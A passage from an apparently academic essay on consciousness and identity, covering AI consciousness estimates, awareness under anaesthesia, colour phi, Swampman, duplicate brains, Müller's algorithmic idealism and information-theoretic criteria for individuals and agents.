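A less ambitious approach is to combine many kinds of evidence and estimate a probability. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) reports a likelihood ratio of 0.433 for the language models of 2024, meaning the evidence was a little less than half as likely if they were conscious as if they weren't. Someone who started at 50 per cent would end at about 30 per cent. The evidence against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was much stronger. The results for language models varied a great deal with the view of consciousness assumed, and the single figure doesn't show most of that disagreement.

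In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (November 2026), Hoel criticised estimates of this kind because they could range from 1 to 80 per cent depending on the assumptions. But he also wrote that a world in which AI had been proven non-conscious was "clearly not our world today". He proposed designing AI systems so that as few theories of consciousness as possible could apply to them, with the lookup table as one model to aim for.

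## Whether two pasts with the same future can differ in experience

Two pasts can be predictively equivalent without having anything in common. A fair coin has only one causal state, so each possible sequence of the next *n* tosses has probability $1/2^n$, whether the last ten tosses were all heads, all tails or any mixture. Even so, equivalence might guarantee that anyone who lived through the two pasts felt the same in both.

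A hypothetical creature is connected to the coin. Heads gives it a jolt of pain and makes it cry out, while tails leaves it comfortable and silent. Neither has any after-effect. Of the 1,024 possible histories of ten flips, 512 end in tails. After any of these 512, the creature is silent and will respond in the same way to whatever comes next. However, it may have had between zero and nine jolts. If predictive equivalence guaranteed the same feelings over the whole past, a past with nine jolts would have felt the same as a past with none.

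Canonical functionalists don't have to accept this. Their profile of a state includes its present output, so the creature is in one state while it cries out and another while it is silent. They hold that matching states have matching experiences, but two histories can pass through different states before ending in matching ones. The parity box shows "even" after two presses of 1 and after two presses of 0, but only in the first case did it show "odd" in between.

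Basing experience on the coin's causal state alone would create a bigger problem. A causal state treats the latest toss as part of the past, and past tosses don't change the odds of later ones, so the coin has only one causal state. The creature would therefore have to feel the same at every moment, whether or not it was crying out.

### Awareness that leaves no memory

Something similar can happen under general anaesthesia. During many operations, the anaesthetist gives one drug to make the patient unconscious and another to paralyse the muscles. If the first drug doesn't fully work, the patient may be conscious but unable to move or speak. Asking patients afterwards misses many of these cases, according to *General Anesthesia*, because people rarely remember what they experienced under the drugs.

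In 1977 the anaesthetist M. E. Tunstall described a way to ask patients during an operation whether they are conscious, now known as the isolated forearm technique. Before giving the paralysing drug, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm to stop the blood flow. This keeps the drug out of the forearm, so the hand can still move. Someone then holds the patient's hand and asks them to squeeze, and to squeeze twice if they are in pain. Researchers take a squeeze on command as a sign of "connected consciousness", meaning awareness of the outside world.

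*Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of 22 studies. One of these, *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues, 2017), covered routine practice at six sites and tested patients just after intubation, when the anaesthetist puts a breathing tube into the windpipe. *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues, 2022) tested people aged 18 to 40 at the same point.

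| Study | Patients | Responded to commands | Remembered anything later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linassi and colleagues | 1,131 | 393 (34.8%) | 30 of the 485 assessed |
| Sanders and colleagues | 260 | 12 (4.6%) | none of the 253 questioned |
| Lennertz and colleagues | 338 | 37 (11%) | one, who recalled the surgery but not the commands |

The young adults' recall figure comes from the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022). ScienceAlert's *Some people are still conscious under anaesthesia* reports that researchers also asked the young adults, an hour after they woke, to recall 16 words they had heard under anaesthesia.

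Response rates vary so much partly because the trials used different drugs and involved different operations. Many of the older trials involved caesarean sections, and Linassi and colleagues classed 16 of the 34 drug regimens as light anaesthesia. In one such trial, from 1993, 29 of 30 women responded and none explicitly remembered the surgery. Linassi and colleagues also rated the quality of the studies as low, so their overall figure of about a third isn't a good estimate of the response rate in ordinary surgery today.

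Five of the 12 responders in the study by Sanders and colleagues squeezed a second time to report pain, as did about half of the young adults who responded.

A squeeze may not show that a patient is feeling anything. Lennertz and colleagues also read out nonsense statements to test whether any voice would set off a movement. Thirteen patients responded to a command but not to nonsense, and four did the reverse. This suggests that some patients understood the words, though the difference was only just statistically significant. However, *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* points out that patients in these studies don't move spontaneously to alert anyone. Some anaesthetists therefore think that the drugs can produce in-between states, in which a patient can follow an instruction without being conscious in the ordinary way. Still,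 a patient's answer to a question about pain provides much of the evidence we normally rely on when we believe people who say they are in pain.

### An aware patient and an unaware one

Suppose Ann wakes up during her operation, understands a command to squeeze twice if she is in pain, and does so. A few minutes later she is unconscious again, and by the time she comes round, no trace of the episode is left in her. Beth, who is otherwise just like Ann, was unconscious throughout. After the two come round, they would respond alike to every question, test or shock. Their histories are therefore input-output equivalent, but only Ann's includes pain.

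An episode can plausibly be an experience without leaving a memory, although someone who denies that the two pasts differ in experience might say otherwise. Suppose Ann squeezes at nine o'clock, and at ten past the anaesthetist decides whether to give her a drug that will erase the memory. If an experience had to leave a memory, giving the drug would make it true that she hadn't been in pain at nine. It is much easier to believe that the drug removes her memory of the pain, not the pain itself. A canonical functionalist can agree, because at nine Ann would have answered questions that Beth would not.

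Real patients don't fully match this pair in several ways. An operation can have lasting effects even if the patient forgets it. *Implicit Memory and Anesthesia* (Linassi, Obert and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 61 studies of implicit memory, which affects what people do without their being able to recall anything. In a typical test, patients hear words under anaesthesia and later complete the beginnings of words, and researchers check whether they favour the ones they heard. Of the 119 groups of patients, 43 (36 per cent) showed some implicit memory. This figure counts groups, not individuals, and the studies weren't limited to patients who had responded to commands. But a patient who reports remembering nothing may still differ slightly from one to whom nobody spoke.

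It is also hard to find a real patient like Beth. A patient who doesn't respond may have heard the command but have too weak a forearm to answer it, or may be conscious of something other than the operation. In *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, researchers gave healthy men an anaesthetic until they stopped responding, then woke them and asked what they had been experiencing. Most reported experiences that came from within, as dreams do. So a comparison of responders with non-responders may be a comparison of two kinds of experience.

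Ann's squeeze leaves a trace in the anaesthetist, who felt it and perhaps wrote it down. If we compare the whole operating theatre and not just the patient, the two histories lead to different futures. We could never identify an experience that left no trace anywhere, because any evidence of it would be a trace. The exact case must therefore remain a thought experiment, though real cases come close enough to make it plausible.

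### The spot that changes colour

Ann was aware for long enough to answer a question. When an experience would have lasted only a fraction of a second, it is less clear whether there is a fact about what someone felt before the memory changed. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue in *Time and the Observer* (1992) that there is sometimes no such fact.

One of their main examples is colour phi, an illusion that Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau studied in the 1970s after a question from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A red spot flashes, and about 200 milliseconds later a green spot flashes a short distance away. People typically report a single spot that moves across and abruptly turns from red to green about halfway, though some see a mixture of the two colours, according to *The color phi phenomenon*. But the brain has no information about the green spot's colour or position until the second flash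 arrives. How can anyone see the change of colour before seeing the green spot?

Dennett and Kinsbourne describe two possible explanations. In the Orwellian one, named after the rewriting of history in *1984*, you see a stationary red spot and then a stationary green one, but your brain almost immediately replaces your memory of this with a false one in which the spot moved. In the Stalinesque one, named after Stalin's show trials, your brain holds back the red spot until the green one has arrived, makes up the movement in between, and only then produces your experience of the whole sequence. You then remember that experience accurately.

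Dennett and Kinsbourne expect that people asked to press a button as soon as they see red would press just as quickly whether or not a green spot followed, and so too early to have waited for it. That seems to favour the Orwellian explanation, but a defender of the Stalinesque one can say that the brain detected the red spot and started the button press before the person was aware of anything. Asking people what they saw doesn't help either, since both explanations predict that they will sincerely report a moving spot.

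The same problem arises with masking. *Postdiction* explains that a second image, shown within about 100 milliseconds of a first, can stop people from seeing the first. Yet when people have to guess whether there were one or two images, they do better than chance. Perhaps the first image influenced them unconsciously, or perhaps they saw it and instantly forgot it.

Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that the choice between the two explanations is "a difference that makes no difference". Both sides can agree about every event in the brain, when it happened and what it led to. They disagree only about whether the false content came in before or after the moment the person became conscious of the spots. Dennett and Kinsbourne think there is no such moment, because there is no single place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner observer to see. Different parts of the brain settle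 different features at different times, and they keep revising the results. This is their "Multiple Drafts" model, in which no draft is the official version of what someone experienced.

They don't say the same about longer periods. If a surgeon implanted a false memory in your brain on Monday of seeing a woman in a hat at Sunday's party, they would agree that you hadn't seen her on Sunday. Their argument therefore gives no reason to doubt that Ann was in pain. The two accounts of colour phi describe the same events in the same brain, but during the operation Ann's brain was doing things that Beth's wasn't.

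A sceptic could still give a Stalinesque account of Ann, in which her hand answered while she felt nothing. But Ann understood a question and answered it appropriately, whereas a button press prepared in advance needs very little processing. If being conscious of something consists in its having enough effects on what one can say, do and think about, clear and unclear cases can differ by degree. Ann's pain would be close to the clear end, and the stationary red spot somewhere in the middle.

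### Is there really no fact about what people saw?

Several critics accused Dennett and Kinsbourne of verificationism, the view that a question has no answer if nobody could find it out. In *Escape from the Cartesian Theater* (1992), a reply to commentators, they deny this and say they are realists about experience. They compare experience to the British Empire, which was also real. The British and the Americans signed a truce on 24 December 1814, but British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks later because the news hadn't reached them. Historians might work out when each official heard about the truce, but there would still be no exact time when the Empire itself did, because the Empire was nothing more than its people and institutions, and they found out at different times.

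This is a good answer to the charge of verificationism. In the case of the rain on the dinosaur's nest, we lack only the evidence. The question about the Empire would have no answer even if we had all the evidence, because it assumes a sharp boundary that doesn't exist.

It is less clear that consciousness lacks a sharp boundary. One commentator suggested that scientists might discover a property that brain events must acquire before people are conscious of them, and that this property would put experiences in a definite order. Dennett and Kinsbourne reply that someone would have to explain why that property, and not another, marks the start of consciousness. They propose that an event becomes conscious when it joins the activity that temporarily dominates the cortex. But dominance comes in degrees, and they see no principled way to say how long or how strong it has to be.

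Some theories would supply a boundary. *Time Slices* describes discrete theories of perception, on which people perceive the world in separate moments, like the frames of a video. If the brain assembled each moment from what it had received over the last few hundred milliseconds, colour phi would have a Stalinesque explanation, because nobody would experience the red spot until the brain had also processed the green one. *The color phi phenomenon* quotes Herzog and colleagues, who think that people's experience of the illusion "must have been constructed retrospectively". Another critic has argued that Dennett and Kinsbourne misdescribe masking, and that there are theoretical reasons to prefer the Stalinesque account of it. Integrated information theorists would presumably also expect a definite answer, because they think that the physical state of the brain determines exactly which experience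 occurs.

These replies show that there might be a fact about what people saw, provided one of these theories is right. People's reports couldn't confirm the theory, because they would be the same either way. Researchers would need other evidence, for example that the theory explains many different illusions better than its rivals. Even then, Dennett and Kinsbourne could accept that the brain works in discrete steps and ask why experience should begin at the end of a step.

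### Swampman

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the philosopher Donald Davidson imagines a being that, unlike Ann and Beth, has no past, but has the same future responses as a living person. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends by name, goes to his house and continues writing his philosophy articles, and nobody notices anything wrong.

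Davidson claims that Swampman doesn't recognise the friends or remember the house, because he has never come across them before. Few people would dispute this. But Davidson goes further and says that Swampman doesn't mean anything by the word "house", and has no thoughts at all, because what people mean depends partly on the things around them when they learned their words, and Swampman has never learned a word.

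Putnam argued for something similar in the 1970s. He imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. When people there say "water", they mean that other liquid, even if they know no chemistry and would say the same things about it as we say about water. This suggests that surroundings and history help determine *what* someone is thinking about, but not that a being with no history doesn't think at all. Swampman walks around puddles and goes back for his keys, so Dennett, who ties belief to the success of predictions based on it, would have little reason to deny him beliefs. Even on Davidson's view, Swampman could presumably start to acquire thoughts by living among people and things, although nothing in his behaviour would show when this happened.

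Davidson supports his view of thought by comparing it with sunburn. Two patches of skin may be exactly alike, but a patch is sunburnt only if the sun burned it. The comparison also suggests a limit to his argument, because two patches that are exactly alike will presumably be equally sore. A thought might need the right history, as a sunburn does, while what someone feels depends on their present condition.

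Several theories of experience from earlier sections imply that Swampman would feel whatever Davidson would have felt. Canonical functionalists would say so because his complete profile is the same as Davidson's, and integrated information theorists because his brain has the same causal structure. Biological naturalists could agree, since he is made of living tissue. Maudlin's assumption that experience depends only on present physical activity implies it too. Chalmers, however, leaves open whether experience depends partly on a system's distant past. Someone who thinks it does could deny that Swampman feels anything, but would have to explain how events long ago can affect present experience without making any difference to the present brain.

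Even if his present experience is exactly like Davidson's, Swampman never lived through Davidson's childhood. He would describe it in detail and feel as though he remembered it, because both depend on his present state, but whether the descriptions are true of him depends on what happened before. A functionalist can therefore say that two subjects in equivalent states have the same experience now, including the same apparent memories, but that their lives have contained very different amounts of pain.

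Suppose lightning struck the hospital and, by the same sort of coincidence, left a replica of Ann in the recovery room. A nurse asks Ann, Beth and the replica whether they felt anything during the operation, and all three say "No, nothing." Ann is wrong and Beth is right. The replica never had an operation, and on Davidson's view its words don't count as an answer.

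## Whether exact duplicates share one perspective

If the lightning that created Swampman had not killed Davidson, there would have been two men with exactly similar brains. Suppose they also had exactly similar experiences for a moment. There might have been two experiences, one in each man, or a single experience occurring in two places.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) uses "Duplication" for the claim that two exact duplicates have two experiences and "Unification" for the claim that there is only one. He treats the number of people as a separate question. One person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or two people might share a single experience. Because a phenomenal perspective belongs to a particular subject, the number of experiences doesn't by itself determine the number of perspectives.

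### Bostrom's case for two experiences

If Unification is true, copying a brain that is in agony adds no pain, so there seems to be no moral objection to doing it. Bostrom finds this hard to believe. Unification also has the odd consequence that anaesthetising one of the two brains would not reduce the amount of pain in the world.

The problem becomes much bigger if the universe is infinite, which Bostrom thinks quite likely. Chance processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. If each experience could exist only once, any pain we caused would have existed anyway.

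Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine scientific evidence. Astronomers measure the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will by chance get a reading of 3.1 degrees even if the true figure is 2.7. We can trust our reading because far more observers get the right answer than the wrong one. But under Unification, an experience counts once however many brains have it, so experiences of reading 3.1 would be as common as experiences of reading 2.7.

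A defender of Unification could respond by counting the brains in which an experience occurs. One pain in two brains might then be twice as bad as one pain in one brain, and we might expect our own readings to be ones that occur in many brains. Bostrom considers such changes to Unification less natural than accepting Duplication. He may be right, but with these changes the two views would differ little in practice.

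Another of his arguments seems unfair to Unification. He says your brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state no brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it enters one that has already occurred in a distant galaxy. But if one experience occurs in two brains, it occurs in yours as much as in the other, so yours needn't stop having experiences.

If Duplication is true, the second experience must begin at some point in the copying. Bostrom assumes for the sake of argument that a computer running the right program has experiences. He imagines splitting such a computer lengthwise by sliding insulation down the middle of every wire and component, where no current was crossing, and then moving the halves apart to leave two computers running the same program. He argues that the second experience begins when the insulation goes in, because from then on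 each half could respond independently. The insulation changes how the machine could respond but not its present physical activity, so anyone who shares Maudlin's assumption that experience depends only on that activity must reject this account.

Bostrom also considers a computer whose parts each follow the program only with a certain probability, but by luck all do so on one run. If the parts are almost perfectly reliable, the machine is running the program, but if they behave completely at random, it is only imitating it. Bostrom sees no sharp line between these cases, and suggests that a run in between might produce a fraction of an experience, say 0.85, in the same sense that two duplicate brains produce two experiences. The fractional experience would feel the same as a whole one.

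If experience can vary in quantity by degrees, there is a new reply to Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips. As chips replace the neurons of Joe, the subject of that argument, his experience of red might shrink in quantity without ever turning pink, so he would have no change to notice. It is hard to understand what 0.85 of an experience would be for the person having it, but a sharp cutoff would also be hard to justify.

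### Zuboff's case for one

Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, imagines two exactly similar brains, one of them yours, at opposite ends of an operating table. A scientist feeds both the same signals, so that in each case it seems to you that you are reading a page. The scientist then swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the other, too quickly to disturb the activity in either. You seem to stay where you are, and this still seems true as the scientist swaps the remaining quarters one by one.

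Yet the final arrangement is the same as if the scientist had swapped the two brains whole, and in that case we would say that you had moved to the other end of the table. Zuboff finds it implausible that the way the brains were exchanged could make such a difference to where you are. He concludes that you were at both ends from the start, having a single experience.

He compares an experience to a novel. If a shop has two copies of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, they are the same novel, with one character called Huck. Swapping the first halves of the copies changes neither the novel nor Huck, and if one copy burns, the novel is still in the shop.

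Bostrom replies that the exchange is equally compatible with two experiences, one at each end of the table, whatever we say about which brain is which. If a mechanic gradually exchanged the parts of two identical bicycles, nobody would infer that there had only ever been one bicycle. Zuboff would answer that a subject can't be half you, even though a brain can be half yours. His argument therefore needs to assume that there is always a definite answer to where a person is, which the philosopher Derek Parfit denied.

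Zuboff then supposes that one brain registers a jab in the back while the other hears a welcome voice. He thinks you have both experiences because each has the same immediate quality of being "mine" and "now", even though neither includes any awareness of the other. All experience has this quality, so he concludes that there is only one subject in all conscious life. This doesn't follow, because different subjects could each experience their own states as "mine", just as different families each call their own house "home".

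Zuboff also offers a statistical argument that there is only one subject. On the ordinary view, you exist only because one particular sperm out of about 200 million reached the egg first, and the same had to happen for each of your ancestors. If there is only one subject, you would have existed whichever sperm had won. Zuboff compares this to finding a thousand coins on the floor, all heads up, and inferring that they are double-headed. But nobody picked you out in advance, as we could have done with a thousand heads. Any other child would have had the same reason to be amazed. Zuboff thinks the outcome was already special for you before it happened, but there was nobody then for it to be special to.

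### A pattern with no location

Zuboff and Bostrom both ask how many experiences two brains have. The physicist Markus Müller rejects the assumption that a first person is located in any brain. In *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2025), he proposes that a first person at a given moment is an abstract pattern of information, which he calls a self state. Brains and computers can encode this pattern. If several encode yours, there is no further fact about which one you are, just as there is no fact about whether the number five is the fingers of your left hand or those of your right.

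Müller's theory has two postulates. The first is that everything there is to say about a first person at a given moment, including about their past and future, depends only on their self state. The second is that chance determines which self state they will be in next. The chance of moving from self state *x* to another self state *y* is whatever an ideal, fully general method of learning from past observations would assign to *y*, given a complete description of *x*. He means an objective chance, not a degree of belief, since many self states don't belong to anything that could have beliefs.

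He has worked this out in a preliminary version called the bit model. A self state is a string of 0s and 1s, and each new moment adds a digit *b*. The chance of that digit is

$$P(b \mid x) = \frac{P(xb)}{P(x)}.$$

Here *P*(*x*) is, apart from a technical adjustment, the probability that a general-purpose computer running a program generated by coin tosses will print a string beginning with *x*. Strings that a short program can produce get a higher probability, so regularities tend to continue. For example, after a long run of 1s, another 1 is very likely. The probabilities vary somewhat with the choice of computer, and Müller accepts as predictions only the results that don't depend on that choice.

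We normally explain why one experience follows another by what happens in the brain and its surroundings. Müller starts from the experiences and tries to explain why there seem to be surroundings at all. He proves that, for any process a computer could simulate, the chance that the digits will settle into following it is at least $2^{-K}$, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the process. This minimum is larger for simpler processes, so someone made only of digits can expect to seem to live in a world with fairly simple laws.

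Suppose a computer runs an exact simulation of you and your surroundings. Müller holds that it makes no sense to ask whether you are the simulated copy or the biological one, though you can meaningfully ask whether the Moon will soon vanish and be replaced by the programmer's laughing face. He says such an event is unlikely even if simulated copies greatly outnumber biological ones, because the chances depend on your pattern and not on how many things encode it.

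Müller concludes that switching off a simulation doesn't kill the people in it, provided that it was receiving nothing from outside, because their self states still have next states. If the programmer interferes by placing a giant pink rabbit next to the house of a simulated woman called Charlie, she will probably go on experiencing a world without the rabbit. The woman who sees the rabbit on the programmer's screen will be in one of Charlie's less likely next states, though Müller thinks she will be conscious if Charlie was. No outside observer could check any of this, so it would be a poor reason to feel relaxed about switching off a simulated person.

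Being in a self state doesn't imply being conscious. You are in one even under anaesthetic, and Müller also applies the idea to the data on a hard disc and to a description of the whole Earth. He treats consciousness as a property of the pattern, so two things that encode the same pattern can't differ in consciousness, but he doesn't try to say which patterns have it. In a talk also called *Algorithmic idealism*, he excludes questions such as whether two people's experiences of red feel the same, and limits his theory to "speakable" observations.

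### More than matching predictions

Under the second postulate, the chances of everything that might happen to someone next depend only on their self state, so anyone in the same self state has the same chances. But two things can have matching futures, as seen from outside, without sharing a self state. If the digits record tosses of a fair coin, all 1,024 possible records of ten tosses belong to one causal state, but in the bit model they are 1,024 different self states. Similarly, positions a and b of the four-position parity box are different patterns if the description includes the hidden count of 0s, although no sequence of presses can distinguish them.

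Having exactly similar conscious experiences isn't enough for two people to share a self state either. A self state also includes unconscious memories, and only one of the two people might have an unconscious memory of a childhood fall.

However, things that share a self state may soon have different histories because their surroundings differ. Some cosmological models predict a vast number of Boltzmann brains, brains that form by chance out of stray matter, with false memories, and usually fall apart almost at once. Some would encode exactly your present self state. Müller holds that however many of these brains exist, you should still expect an ordinary evening, because that is the more regular continuation of your pattern.

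### Freya in two rooms

In *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, Jones and Müller (2024) describe a thought experiment in which a machine copies a woman called Freya. One copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. Once each has seen the colour, the experimenters put both back to sleep, erase their memories of the rooms and merge them into a single Freya, who wakes somewhere else.

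Jones and Müller discuss two theories of personal identity that give further ways to count. David Lewis held that a person is a whole life stretched out in time, and that two people can share part of their lives, as two roads can share a stretch. On his view, one person's life goes through the blue room and another's through the green room, and the two lives overlap before and after. Theodore Sider held that a person is a single momentary stage, related to earlier and later stages.

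The table assumes that the copies have exactly similar experiences and the same self state after they wake but before they open their eyes.

| View | What we count | Before copying | Awake, eyes shut | Seeing the rooms | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | experiences | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Unification | experiences | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Zuboff | subjects | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Müller | self states | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
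| Lewis | persons | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sider | momentary persons | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If each subject has one perspective, the rows for Zuboff, Lewis and Sider also give the number of perspectives. Zuboff holds that a single subject sees both blue and green, but that nothing connects the two experiences. Bostrom leaves the number of subjects open. Müller says that the question "how many agents are there?" has no exact answer, so his row gives only the number of patterns that Freya's body or bodies encode.

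The bit model can't represent the merger because its strings only get longer. Each string therefore has only one possible predecessor, but the final Freya would need two. Müller is working on a version that allows forgetting. Until he has one, the last figure in his row depends only on the postulates.

After the merger, Freya might wonder whether she was ever in the green room. Erasing her memories doesn't undo what happened there, just as it didn't undo Ann's pain. On Sider's view, "I was in the green room" and "I was in the blue room" are both true, because each room contained a suitably related earlier stage. "I was in both rooms at once" is false, because no single stage was in both.

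It is harder to tell her beforehand how likely she is to see green. Physicists can tell her that one copy will see green and the other blue, but nothing in classical physics corresponds to "the colour that Freya will see". Jones and Müller point out that any probability she chose would therefore fit everything an outside observer could measure. The philosopher Adam Elga's principle of indifference suggests 50 per cent, because two copies who haven't yet opened their eyes have no reason to favour either room. Jones and Müller treat this as one rule Freya could add to physics, not a consequence of it.

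### What are the chances chances of?

Müller has debated his theory with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who believes that we all inhabit an external physical world. Their joint paper, *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), is an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to clarify their disagreement.

McQueen asks what the chances in the second postulate refer to. If surgeons transplanted the two halves of a patient's brain into different bodies, Müller's theory would give the patient about a 50 per cent chance of continuing as each. If a self is something extra that jumps from one self state to the next, it would jump into one body, and the other would walk and talk without a self.

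If a self is instead just a series of connected states, as Parfit thought, something has to connect them. McQueen thinks that continuity in space and time normally does this, but self states aren't in space or time. Psychological similarity doesn't settle which state comes next, because your present state is similar to ones in which you read the next sentence, reread this one or stop reading. We can't define a self as the most probable series of states either, because then nothing improbable could happen to anyone.

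Müller replies that he doesn't need selves in addition to self states. If a machine copies Alice, then copies both copies, and so on for *n* rounds, there will be $2^n$ people at the end. If their patterns are conscious, all of them are conscious, and no body is empty. The chances tell Alice what to expect for herself and don't concern any event an outsider could record. He adds that physicists use the probabilities in quantum theory successfully without agreeing on what they mean.

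This deals with the empty bodies but not with McQueen's original question. If all the people at the end are equally continuations of Alice, it is unclear what would make it true that she became one of them and not another. The comparison with quantum theory is also weak, because physicists can repeat an experiment and count the results. Müller acknowledges this difference and agrees that he needs to say more about what the chances mean.

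McQueen also questions whether the theory makes an ordinary evening more likely than a Boltzmann brain's collapse. Müller has said that an insect's self state might contain traces of the table edge ahead, even if the insect is unaware of it, and so make a fall likely. McQueen suggests that a Boltzmann brain's self state might likewise contain traces of the surrounding chaos, making its collapse likely. Müller answers that nearly all such brains would have almost nothing in common with their surroundings, even in their unconscious parts, because they formed by chance.

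That is a good answer for typical Boltzmann brains. But Müller concedes that people never know their whole self state, and that he still has to explain what they should expect when they know only part of it. Duplicates wouldn't know their whole self state either, so two copies might give identical answers to every question about their thoughts and still not know whether they shared a self state.

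### Evidence and ways of counting

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements. In principle, experimenters could find out whether two brains were in the same physical state, whether the halves of a split computer could work independently, and what each Freya saw. Müller's argument that his theory agrees with physics would fail if physicists discovered processes that no computer could simulate. His theory's prediction of a world with simple laws is weaker evidence for it, because someone who believes in an external world with simple laws expects the same observations.

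Freya could not test a probability of seeing green by repeating the experiment. Suppose the machine copies her, then copies each copy, and so on for ten rounds without any merging. In each round, one copy from every pair goes to a blue room and the other to a green one. At the end there are 1,024 Freyas, one for each possible sequence of colours. Of these, 252 have seen green exactly five times, but ten have seen it nine times and might take this as confirmation that the chance of green was 90 per cent. We could tell those ten that they were untypical only if we assumed that every copy counts equally, which the test was meant to establish.

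Other disagreements are about how to count. Lewis and Sider can agree about every stage of Freya's life and how the stages are related, and differ only over what to call a person. Duplication and Unification can be equally close. If someone says that two brains share one pain, but would anaesthetise both and consider the treatment half finished after the first, they disagree with Bostrom only about the word "one". But a person who would make a thousand copies of a brain in agony, on the grounds that the pain already exists, has a moral disagreement with him that brain scans could not resolve.

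## What prediction can and cannot do in individuating agents

Software can already run in thousands of copies at once, so counting duplicates is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. People who deal with such systems may need to tell agents from mere mechanisms, sort agents into kinds, or follow one particular agent through time. Prediction is enough for most of the sorting. It also helps tell agents from mechanisms, though less than it seems to. It can't by itself show that today's agent is the same one as yesterday's.

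### Individuals that predict themselves

In *The information theory of individuality* (2020), Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues imagine visitors to another planet who want to find its living individuals without knowing what life there looks like. Familiar signs such as membranes or reproduction might mislead them. For example, most worker ants in many species never reproduce, yet the colony persists and adapts. Krakauer and colleagues propose looking instead for collections of things that carry information from their past into their future.

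The visitors would measure many variables over time and draw a provisional line around some of them. Let $S$ be the present state of everything inside the line, $S'$ its state one step later, and $E$ the present state of everything outside. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*, and $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ is the reduction for someone who already knows *Z*. What the present reveals about the system's next state then splits into two parts:

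$$I(S'; S, E) = I(S'; S) + I(S'; E \mid S)$$

Krakauer and colleagues write $A^*$ for $I(S'; S)$, which measures how well the system's current state predicts its next one, and associate high values with organisms. They write $nC$ for $I(S'; E \mid S)$, which measures how much the environment adds to that prediction. It is high when the surroundings drive the system, as temperature differences drive a vortex in a fluid. A third measure, $A = I(S'; S \mid E)$, is how much the system's current state adds to a prediction made from the environment alone, and they associate it with "colonial" individuals, such as groups of microbes that regulate themselves through constant interaction with their surroundings.

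The simple devices below show how the measures behave. In each, the system is in one of two equally likely states, and a fair coin determines each external input.

| System | $A^*$ | $A$ | *nC* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A penny that nobody touches | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| The display of the parity box | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A lamp that copies the latest input | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

We can predict the parity box's next word with certainty from its present word and the next button, but the present word alone doesn't help. The penny gets the highest possible score for a system with two states, although it only lies on a shelf. Krakauer and colleagues say that persistence isn't enough and that an individual also needs some way to correct errors, as a body does when it regulates its temperature. They say this helps to distinguish living things from other physical systems.

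The measures also don't show where an individual ends and its environment begins. Adding variables to the system can never lower $A^*$ or $A$, so two untouched pennies in different houses score 2 bits together and 1 bit each. According to *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, a true individual predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and any addition makes the prediction worse. No system could meet the second condition on the raw scores. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that finding exact boundaries would require a penalty for size, but they don't propose one. Searching for the boundaries could also take a long time. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that *n* variables can be divided into a system and an environment in $2^n - 2$ ways, which is over a million for twenty variables.

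All these quantities come from the statistics of what happens, so they reveal little about how it happens. In an earlier version of the work, *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues accept that the approach "forfeits mechanism" in return for generality.

### Agents and devices

A vortex keeps going without pursuing anything, so finding individuals isn't the same as finding agents. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from Dennett's idea that we credit a thing with goals when doing so makes it easier to predict, and turn it into a calculation:

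$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{history}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the system's actions, given its observations, averaged over the goals it might be pursuing. $M_d$ is the same probability averaged over rules that simply link inputs to outputs. The formula assumes that "agent" and "device" were equally likely before anyone saw the system act.

Orseau and colleagues compared two descriptions of a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device description, the triangle chooses each move from its last move and whatever is in front of it. In the agent description, it heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. When it ran in circles or turned at each wall,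 its moves were much more probable under the device description. The triangle didn't have to be efficient to count as an agent. It once took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and its moves were still more probable under the agent description.

On another run, the triangle set off for the magenta balloon but turned back and went to the green one. The calculation favoured an agent if the observer allowed for changes of mind, and a device otherwise. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer's assumptions because they are calculating a subjective probability. They also assume that someone has already separated the system from its surroundings, which is the problem Krakauer and colleagues were trying to solve.

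The calculation uses only what the system did. A clockwork toy with the route to the magenta balloon stored in its gears would make the same moves as a triangle that wanted to get there, so it would get the same score. A longer record from a varied maze would usually reveal the difference, but only because the maze happened to include situations in which the two would move differently.

### Changing the consequences

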